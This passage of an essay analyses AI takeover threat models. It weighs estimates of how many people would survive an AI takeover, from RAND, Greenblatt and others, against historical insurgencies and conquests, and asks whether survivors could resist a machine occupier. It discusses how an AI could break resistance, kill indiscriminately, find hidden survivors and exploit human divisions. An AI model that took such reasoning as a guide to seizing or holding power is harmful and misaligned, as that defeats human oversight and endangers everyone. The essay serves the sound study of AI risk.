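| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

To reduce 820,000 survivors to 5,000, the AI would have to kill about 163 of every 164. These survivors would also be the hardest people to kill, because they had already lived through the first attack.

Where the 820,000 survivors would live depends on why they survived. If they happen to be immune, they would be scattered at random, one in every 10,000 people. London would have about 900 and a town of 20,000 would have two, who probably wouldn't know about each other. They would be near the machines but have no organisation. If the disease never reached them, they would live in whole communities with boats, gardens and leaders, but probably too far from any factory or data centre to attack one.

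Survivors might also die out later. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon warn that a much smaller population would be less able to withstand natural disasters. Even a group large enough to recover could face a high risk of extinction from the next catastrophe. The table gives the number of people alive after the attack, but the number alive twenty years later could be much lower.

### Rotterdam and the price of control

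The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, replied to RAND the following month with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that the team gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. Its main objection is that conquerors usually win by breaking people's ability or will to resist, rather than by killing everybody. Once an AI had broken human resistance, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

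The Observatory uses the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The bombing killed about one in 7,800 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, or 0.013%. At the same rate, an AI could take over today's world by killing about a million people. RAND's example is almost the reverse, with about 0.01% of people surviving.

The figure leaves out the five days of fighting before the bombing, when more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died. Including them raises the toll to roughly 0.04%, which is about three times as high but still tiny, so the conclusion doesn't change.

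It is less clear that the rest of the analogy holds. The Observatory implies that nine million Dutch people decided to give up, but the army's commander surrendered on their behalf. The government had already left for London and stayed in the war, and some people at home later joined a resistance. An AI would need many governments to surrender, and some might refuse, as the United States and China do in Clymer's story. The Dutch could also expect most of them to survive an occupation. People who believed a machine would kill them whatever they did would have much less reason to stop fighting, so the AI would have to convince them otherwise.

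The occupation that followed the surrender supports the Observatory's argument better than the bombing does. After gaining control with little effort, the occupiers deported and murdered more than 100,000 Dutch Jews, about 90 times as many people as had died in the bombing. Allied armies eventually freed the Netherlands from outside, but after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside forces to do the same.

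A reader of the reply complained that the Observatory was unfairly changing the criteria, since RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. The answer was that control makes killing easier, because a ruler can order some people to kill others or have a few people build weapons without telling them what the weapons are for, and that an AI would have billions of years to kill everyone.

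This explains well how an AI could cause extinction, but not why it would, and the Observatory says only that extinction would follow "if desired". If the AI doesn't desire it, a takeover that kills as small a share of people as Rotterdam did would leave more than 99.9% alive. The survivors would also have just seen that resistance was hopeless, or at least come to believe it.

### Remote islands and a growing machine economy

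The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters and specialists to estimate the chances of various catastrophes and to try to change each other's minds. For AI, it counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. One participant wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is "incredibly difficult". Forecasters argued that the large populations already living in remote and harsh places could survive a nuclear or biological attack, and that an AI might not bother to hunt them because they would pose no threat.

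AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run largely by volunteers, responds to this argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*. It agrees that people are resilient and that many would survive even a global nuclear war. But it argues that a nuclear explosion has a limited radius and antibodies limit a pandemic, whereas an AI that controlled the world could keep expanding its industry until it ran short of matter and energy. The AI might cover the land with power stations and data centres, warm the planet with their waste heat, or take the planet apart for materials, and the islanders would then die without being attacked.

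People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines started from that rate and kept doubling their energy use, using a source other than sunlight, such as nuclear fusion, their waste heat would roughly match the absorbed sunlight after only 12 or 13 doublings. By the simplest physics, this would raise the Earth's average temperature from about 15°C to more than 60°C.

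At one doubling a year, that would take about 13 years. At 2% a year, which is closer to how fast human economies grow, it would take more than four centuries. So remote communities might have a decade or many generations, depending on how fast the machines expand. The AI might also have reasons to stop expanding, or the machines could move their industry into space, where waste heat would not warm the Earth.

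Soares suggests that an AI might also destroy the places where people live to burn the living matter there for energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. It seems about right, since the plants on an average square metre of land hold something like 130 megajoules and about 16 megajoules of sunlight fall on it each day. But burning every forest on Earth would yield little more energy than a week of sunlight, which would matter only to an AI in a desperate hurry.

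The argument from machine industry conflicts with one of RAND's conclusions. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon think extinction isn't plausible unless somebody intends it, partly because anyone heating the planet on that scale would have to hide it from other people. That is reasonable while human governments can still step in. After a decisive takeover, the AI would have nobody to hide from and could overheat the planet as a side effect of its work. It might therefore cause extinction without meeting RAND's first condition, the objective of killing everyone.

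Remote communities would also have the same problem as Wells's artilleryman in his drains. As AISafety.info presents the argument, an AI would leave them alone only as long as they didn't start to rebuild civilisation.

### How Greenblatt reaches one half

Greenblatt's estimate in Redwood Research's notes is the most explicit, and it assumes the AIs have already won. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he reached his numbers. He considers three causes of death.

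| Cause of death | Greenblatt's chance of extinction from it | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Machine industry expands and destroys what people need to live | 15% | A 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, which includes the 15% |
| The AI actively wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and killing to keep power | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction |

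Adding up the middle column and rounding gives about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of humanity that dies is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

He rounds this to 50%, or about four billion people. The figure is an average over very different futures, including some in which nobody survives and others in which the takeover kills almost no one, so it doesn't mean he expects half of humanity to die. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly guesses that the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths is nearer to 50% than 99%.

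Deaths from the takeover itself are the hardest to estimate. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. Like Christiano, he thinks a weaker AI would probably kill more people. Having many rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from a mass killing. But an AI that still relied on human allies might have a reason to avoid one.

Greenblatt doesn't think the exact numbers matter much for what people should do now, because a takeover would leave humanity without power and probably ruin much of its future whether it killed 25% of people or 90%.

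### Alive because the AI allows it

Greenblatt thinks that if AIs held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. In his estimate, nearly everyone who survives does so because the AI spares them or doesn't want to expand quickly, not because they hid well.

Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the machines' industry by less than a month, losing the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So even a very slight wish to keep people alive, perhaps picked up in training, could be enough. Others, such as aliens the AI meets later, might also offer it something in return for sparing people. Greenblatt includes *acausal trade* as well, in which parties who can never communicate make a bargain by predicting what the other would do.

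He guesses that the AI has at least a slight motive of this kind in about 85% of takeovers, but that there is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might simply never get round to it, much as large organisations tend to neglect their smallest priorities. That gives

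0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt then raises the total to about 75%, because some AIs might care a lot about people and others might not want to expand quickly. The remaining 25% is his chance that industry kills a high fraction of humanity.

Whether an AI would see sparing humanity as a small sacrifice depends on how it measures the loss. A billionth of everything it could reach might still include whole galaxies. An AI willing to give up a tiny *share* of its resources for humanity would accept that loss. One that compared the Earth directly with a galaxy might not, even if it preferred people alive to dead, all else being equal.

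One reader of the notes gives no more than a 10 to 15% chance that the AI would care even a little. The reader allows about 1% for concern that it learned in training, 1% for acausal trade with humans in parallel worlds, and 5 to 10% for dealings with aliens. With 15% in place of Greenblatt's 85%, the calculation becomes

0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12

so machine industry would kill most people in nearly nine takeovers out of ten, compared with one in four in Greenblatt's version. Changing this one guess matters far more than any plausible change to the other numbers.

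The reader argues that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Any concern that survived would more likely be warped, so that the AI might, for example, fill its computers with crude simulated humans who praise it all day. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't quite justify such low odds. An AI that didn't care enough about people to leave them in charge may still have cared about them somewhat. Many people who would never give up their house to a colony of bats would still put up a bat box. Nobody knows whether AIs would resemble people in this way, and neither figure comes from a measurement.

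### Why survivors and fighters are different numbers

None of these estimates includes a chance that survivors could resist. Greenblatt's notes mention resistance only as a reason for more deaths. An AI that had won but was still slightly threatened might improve its odds of keeping power by killing most people, and he counts those deaths as part of the takeover.

Fighting could therefore lower people's chance of surviving. Greenblatt's AI spares people because doing so delays it by less than a month. If saboteurs set its industry back by a year, sparing people would mean at least twelve times as much delay, and a motive that was just strong enough to save them might no longer be enough. This doesn't apply to an AI as far ahead as the one Christiano describes, which could stop the sabotage with almost no effort.

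Resistance could be stronger after a takeover that leaves fewer survivors. If Greenblatt is right that weaker AIs kill more people, the takeovers with the fewest survivors may include those in which the machines are easiest to hurt. Eight million hungry people facing an AI that could barely keep its own power stations running might have better prospects than eight billion facing one that had won while killing relatively few people.

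Unlike a headcount, an estimate of resistance would have to cover how many survivors live where the AI can't watch them, whether they can reach anything it depends on, and how quickly it can repair what they break. RAND's work comes closest, because it treats isolated communities as an obstacle that the AI must overcome. But Vermeer and his colleagues consider only whether the AI could reach those communities, not whether the people in them could harm it.

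## What wars against occupiers show

The closest real examples of people fighting on after a defeat come from wars against human governments and occupiers. Scholars have compared hundreds of these wars. The weaker side often lasts for years and sometimes wins. The reasons it lasts matter more here than how often it wins, because a machine might not have the weaknesses that rebels exploit in human armies.

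### Why modern armies do worse

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. They included only wars that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and in which the rebels fought mainly as guerrillas. They counted a state as the winner if it destroyed the rebel organisation or ended the war without making any political concession.

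Great powers won nearly 81% of these wars before the First World War but only 40% afterwards. Other states fell from 80% to 33%.

Lyall and Wilson blame modern armies' reliance on vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the people around them, often brutally, and so learned who led each place and who resented whom. Modern armies bring fuel and spare parts from home, use many of their soldiers to run and repair vehicles, and live on large bases, so they learn less about local people. Lyall and Wilson call this "information starvation". Soldiers who can't tell rebels from bystanders punish both, which gives bystanders a reason to join the rebels for protection.

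In wars from 1918 onward, the expected chance of winning was 50% lower for the most mechanised quarter of armies than for the least mechanised quarter, with a margin of error from 7% to 89%. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while other states won 41 of 103. States may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly, which would make the helicopters look less effective than they are.

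Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had a tank or armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers, while the 101st Airborne had one vehicle, usually an unarmoured Humvee, for every 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, and set up a telephone line for anonymous tips. A task force built around the 4th had 75% more soldiers but ran only 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles, and was slow to notice the growing insurgency. The 4th may have had a harder job, since its area included Saddam Hussein's birthplace. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison "suggestive, not definitive".

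Later work complicates this account. If armies with more vehicles can't tell rebels from bystanders, they should kill more civilians, but Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines* (2023) found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016. *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, draws on two researchers' work following American and British units as they rotated through Iraq. It concludes that an army's mix of vehicles and infantry is only part of the explanation.

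The machines in this research's title are tanks and trucks with people inside, not robots like those in *The Terminator*. They do badly because the people inside know too little about the place where they are fighting.

The sample also leaves out resistance that occupiers crushed early. A movement that had killed only ten soldiers by then would fall below the threshold, and Lyall and Wilson say they have surely missed nineteenth-century groups whose whole societies a state destroyed. So the peoples most likely to be missing from the win rates are those who were defeated most completely, and they most resemble humanity after a machine victory.

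### Sponsors, refuges and time

In *How Insurgencies End* (2010), RAND's Ben Connable and Martin Libicki studied 89 insurgencies and found a median length of ten years. Among conflicts with a clear winner, insurgents backed by a foreign state won about 67% of the time, compared with 20% when the sponsor withdrew completely. Insurgents also rarely survived or won without a sanctuary, and hiding places inside the country may have been as valuable as friendly territory across a border.

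Connable and Libicki warn that these are correlations. For example, a sponsor may abandon rebels because they are already losing. They also found that the longer a war went on, the more likely the government was to win it, though the relationship was weak. This is contrary to the common belief that rebels win just by lasting.

Another RAND team, led by Christopher Paul, studied 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. Paul's article in The Strategist, *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), reports that every government that won had an adaptable army, was committed to the fight, and cut the insurgents' supply of money, recruits and equipment. No government that lost met all three conditions. Winning governments were also strong enough to force the insurgents to fight as guerrillas. A machine that had just beaten the world's armies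 would have that strength from the start, and it would probably meet the other conditions more easily than most human governments.

The twelve wars that Paul's team left out of its statistics are in some ways the most relevant, because people were resisting rulers the rest of the world had come to regard as illegitimate. Paul explains in *Paths to victory* that the end of colonialism or apartheid decided these wars, so the quality of the army made little difference. But a machine that ruled the whole planet would have no foreign governments or voters to shame it into leaving.

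The team also built a scorecard of 15 good and 11 bad features of a government's campaign, which correctly sorted every past case into wins and losses. In *Counterinsurgency Scorecard*, Paul, Clarke and colleagues (2013) had experts use it to score Afghanistan as of early 2013, and the Afghan government came out narrowly among the winners. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, as American troops were leaving. Paul and colleagues had cautioned that a perfect fit to past wars doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, and their experts had worried about what would happen after foreign forces withdrew. Lessons from past human wars are hard to apply even to another human war, so applying them to a machine occupier needs more caution still.

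### Why strong states give up

The political scientist Andrew Mack gave a classic explanation of these defeats in "Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars" (1975). Rebels in a distant country usually can't invade the great power they are fighting, so only the rebels have to fight for their survival. As the war drags on, voters, soldiers and politicians in the stronger country begin to ask whether it is worth continuing. The rebels can lose most of the battles and still win if they keep going until the other side gives up. Lyall and Wilson give the example of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, which won largely through its effect on politics in France.

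Mack's argument seems to conflict with RAND's finding that governments tend to outlast rebels. The difference may be partly because many governments in RAND's study were fighting in their own country and couldn't withdraw. Lyall and Wilson found that being a foreign occupier lowered a state's expected chance of winning by 59% in wars since 1918.

A machine that ruled the Earth would be as foreign as any occupier, but like a home government, it would have nowhere to withdraw to. It might also expect people to switch it off if they won. The war would then be total for both sides, and the difference in commitment that Mack described would disappear.

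### Cortés, Pizarro and the last Inca state

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, argues in "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover" (2020) that a small force can take over a large part of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo points out that the conquerors' technology was better than their enemies' but not enormously so, and argues that an AI with modest advantages and few resources might do something similar.

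Critics objected that disease explained much of the Europeans' success. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac within months. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and his sons then fought a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading more history. His best counterexample is Albuquerque, because the people of the Indian Ocean ports had long lived with many of the same diseases as Europeans.

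The other objection is that Cortés had far more than 500 men on his side, because tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside him. Kokotajlo fairly counts diplomatic cunning among the conquerors' advantages, but that cunning depended on divisions Cortés could exploit. An AI would find plenty of human quarrels to exploit too, and it might be able to make its own plague. The two objections therefore weaken the claim that a small lead in technology is enough, but they do little to make an AI takeover seem less likely.

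Pizarro's victory was also less final than it looked in 1532. The Spanish crowned Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac, as a puppet emperor. He escaped in 1536 and besieged Cusco, the Inca capital, with an army that chroniclers put at 100,000 or more. Fewer than 200 Spaniards, along with their native allies, held out for about ten months. When the siege failed, Manco retreated to Vilcabamba, a region of steep, forested valleys northwest of Cusco, and he and three of his sons ruled an independent state there until 1572.

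Vilcabamba lasted partly because horses were of little use in its forests and partly because the Spanish were busy fighting one another. Spanish expeditions raided it in the 1530s but didn't hold it. Manco was killed by Spanish fugitives he was sheltering. Later officials preferred to bargain with his sons. Sayri Tupac left in the 1550s in exchange for estates near Cusco, and Titu Cusi agreed to a treaty in 1566.

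In 1572, after the Incas killed a Spanish envoy, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent in an army of Spaniards and native allies. It took Vilcabamba within months, and Toledo had the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, beheaded in Cusco.

The state therefore survived for about 35 years and fell soon after the Spanish made a serious effort to destroy it. After the 1530s it never came close to driving them out. Other peoples held out longer: the Itza Maya of what is now Guatemala kept their kingdom until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile were still independent when Spain lost its American empire. But Spain had not already conquered either people, so they are better examples of avoiding a takeover than of recovering from one.

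### Occupied Europe

Germany controlled most of continental Europe in the early 1940s, and resistance movements formed in every occupied country. They hid people, collected intelligence, derailed trains and killed collaborators. In nearly every country, though, it took Allied armies to end the occupation.

The Polish resistance tried to free Warsaw in August 1944, as the Soviet army approached. The Soviets stopped across the river, and the Germans crushed the rising in 63 days, killing an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 civilians. The best counterexample is Yugoslavia, where Josip Broz Tito's Partisans freed large areas themselves and had several hundred thousand fighters by late 1944. But the Allies supplied them with weapons, the Soviet army helped them take Belgrade, and Germany had to send most of its best troops to other fronts.

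The Dutch railway strike is the closest historical test of whether workers could resist a ruler who needs them. In September 1944 some 30,000 railway workers stopped work at the request of the Dutch government in exile, to help an Allied advance. The strikers had leverage, but the Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments to the western cities. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter, though the blockade was only one of its causes. The strike lasted until the Allies liberated the country the following May.

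Sabotaging a single weak point had a similar limit. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain destroyed the equipment at Vemork that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The Germans had it working again within months. The supply ended only after an American bombing raid and the sinking of a ferry carrying the remaining stock.

### Four supports and a machine occupier

These cases suggest that insurgents last because they have sanctuary and outside support, and because their enemy can't tell them from civilians and has limited will to fight.

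Sanctuary would be the hardest to keep in a form useful for fighting. The best sanctuaries lie behind a border that the enemy hesitates to cross, and a worldwide takeover would leave no such borders. Hiding places inside machine territory might last longer. A quiet group might stay hidden in a mine for years, even if factories made 100 million drones a year, the low end of the forecast for 2030 described earlier. One year's output would provide about one drone for every 1.5 square kilometres of land, but a small drone usually flies for less than an hour and can't see into a mine. A group that went out to attack would leave tracks, and Lyall and Wilson found no evidence that mountainous country helps insurgents win.

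Outside support would have to come from a rival AI, and the success rates in RAND's study suggest that the survivors would fare badly if that AI stopped helping.

An AI occupier might largely escape the ignorance of human occupiers. Lyall and Wilson, writing about human armies in 2009, argue that no technology can replace the knowledge soldiers gain by walking around and talking to people. But an AI that spoke every language could talk to millions of people at once and listen to their phones. It would also never leave, which matters because soldiers in Iraq noticed that tips dried up near the end of their tours, when locals began to fear what would happen to informers after the unit went home.

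The AI would still need information from people and devices. In places without electricity, most cameras and phones would not work, and survivors who spoke only face to face would be hard to overhear. Connable and Libicki treat civilians' willingness to report on rebels as a sign that a government is doing well, and they note that rebels can flood a tip line with false reports. An AI could probably recruit informers with food or medicine, although people who thought it meant to kill them all would have less reason to help.

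A machine without voters or casualties would probably not give up as France did in Algeria, but its human followers might. If it relied on human guards, as the AI in Clymer's story does, they could desert or change sides, which Connable and Libicki consider one of the main signs that a war is turning. The machine could also neglect the resistance while it had more urgent things to do, as Spain neglected Vilcabamba for decades.

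### Killing without telling people apart

An occupier that can't identify rebels can kill everyone who might be one. Most research on insurgencies treats this as a mistake, because it drives frightened people to the rebels. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012) concludes that repression "wins phases, but usually not cases".

Miller's *On Winning Hearts and Minds* gives figures from Paul's later study. Governments relied mainly on force in 44 of the 59 wars and won 17 of them, or 39% (Miller's article prints 32%, which doesn't match the counts). Governments that mixed force with other methods did better, winning 73% of the other 15.

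Some evidence suggests that even indiscriminate violence can reduce resistance. In "Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?" (2009), Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it hadn't. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others. The study covers only attacks around particular villages over a short period, so it doesn't show that the shelling won the war. In Serbia in 1941, the German army shot up to 100 hostages for each of its soldiers killed. It had broken the uprising there by the end of the year, but the Partisans regrouped in Bosnia and kept growing.

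In "Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves" (2007), Alexander Downes argues that this kind of violence can work if the population supporting the rebels is small, the territory is limited, and the rebels have no outside help. His main case is the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain burned the Boers' farms and put their families in camps, where about 28,000 people died, most of them children. The Boer fighters, who had no ally and nowhere left to get food, surrendered.

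Human occupiers usually have reasons not to kill everyone. They want taxes, labour or a friendly government, and they may worry about how voters at home or other states will react. Even so, Lyall and Wilson say that states facing well-established rebels typically turn to mass killing out of frustration. An AI that needed no workers would have fewer reasons for restraint. It would also have little reason to worry that killing would drive people to the rebels. People join rebels for safety, and a resistance that couldn't hide its own members from drones couldn't offer any.

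The survivors of a takeover that killed most of humanity would meet two of Downes's conditions, since they would be few and would have no outside help unless a rival AI provided it. But their territory could be the whole planet. RAND's example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people implies 820,000 survivors. If they were spread evenly over the Earth's land, there would be one person for every 180 square kilometres. Finding them all would be slow, even for a machine that had no reason to spare anyone.
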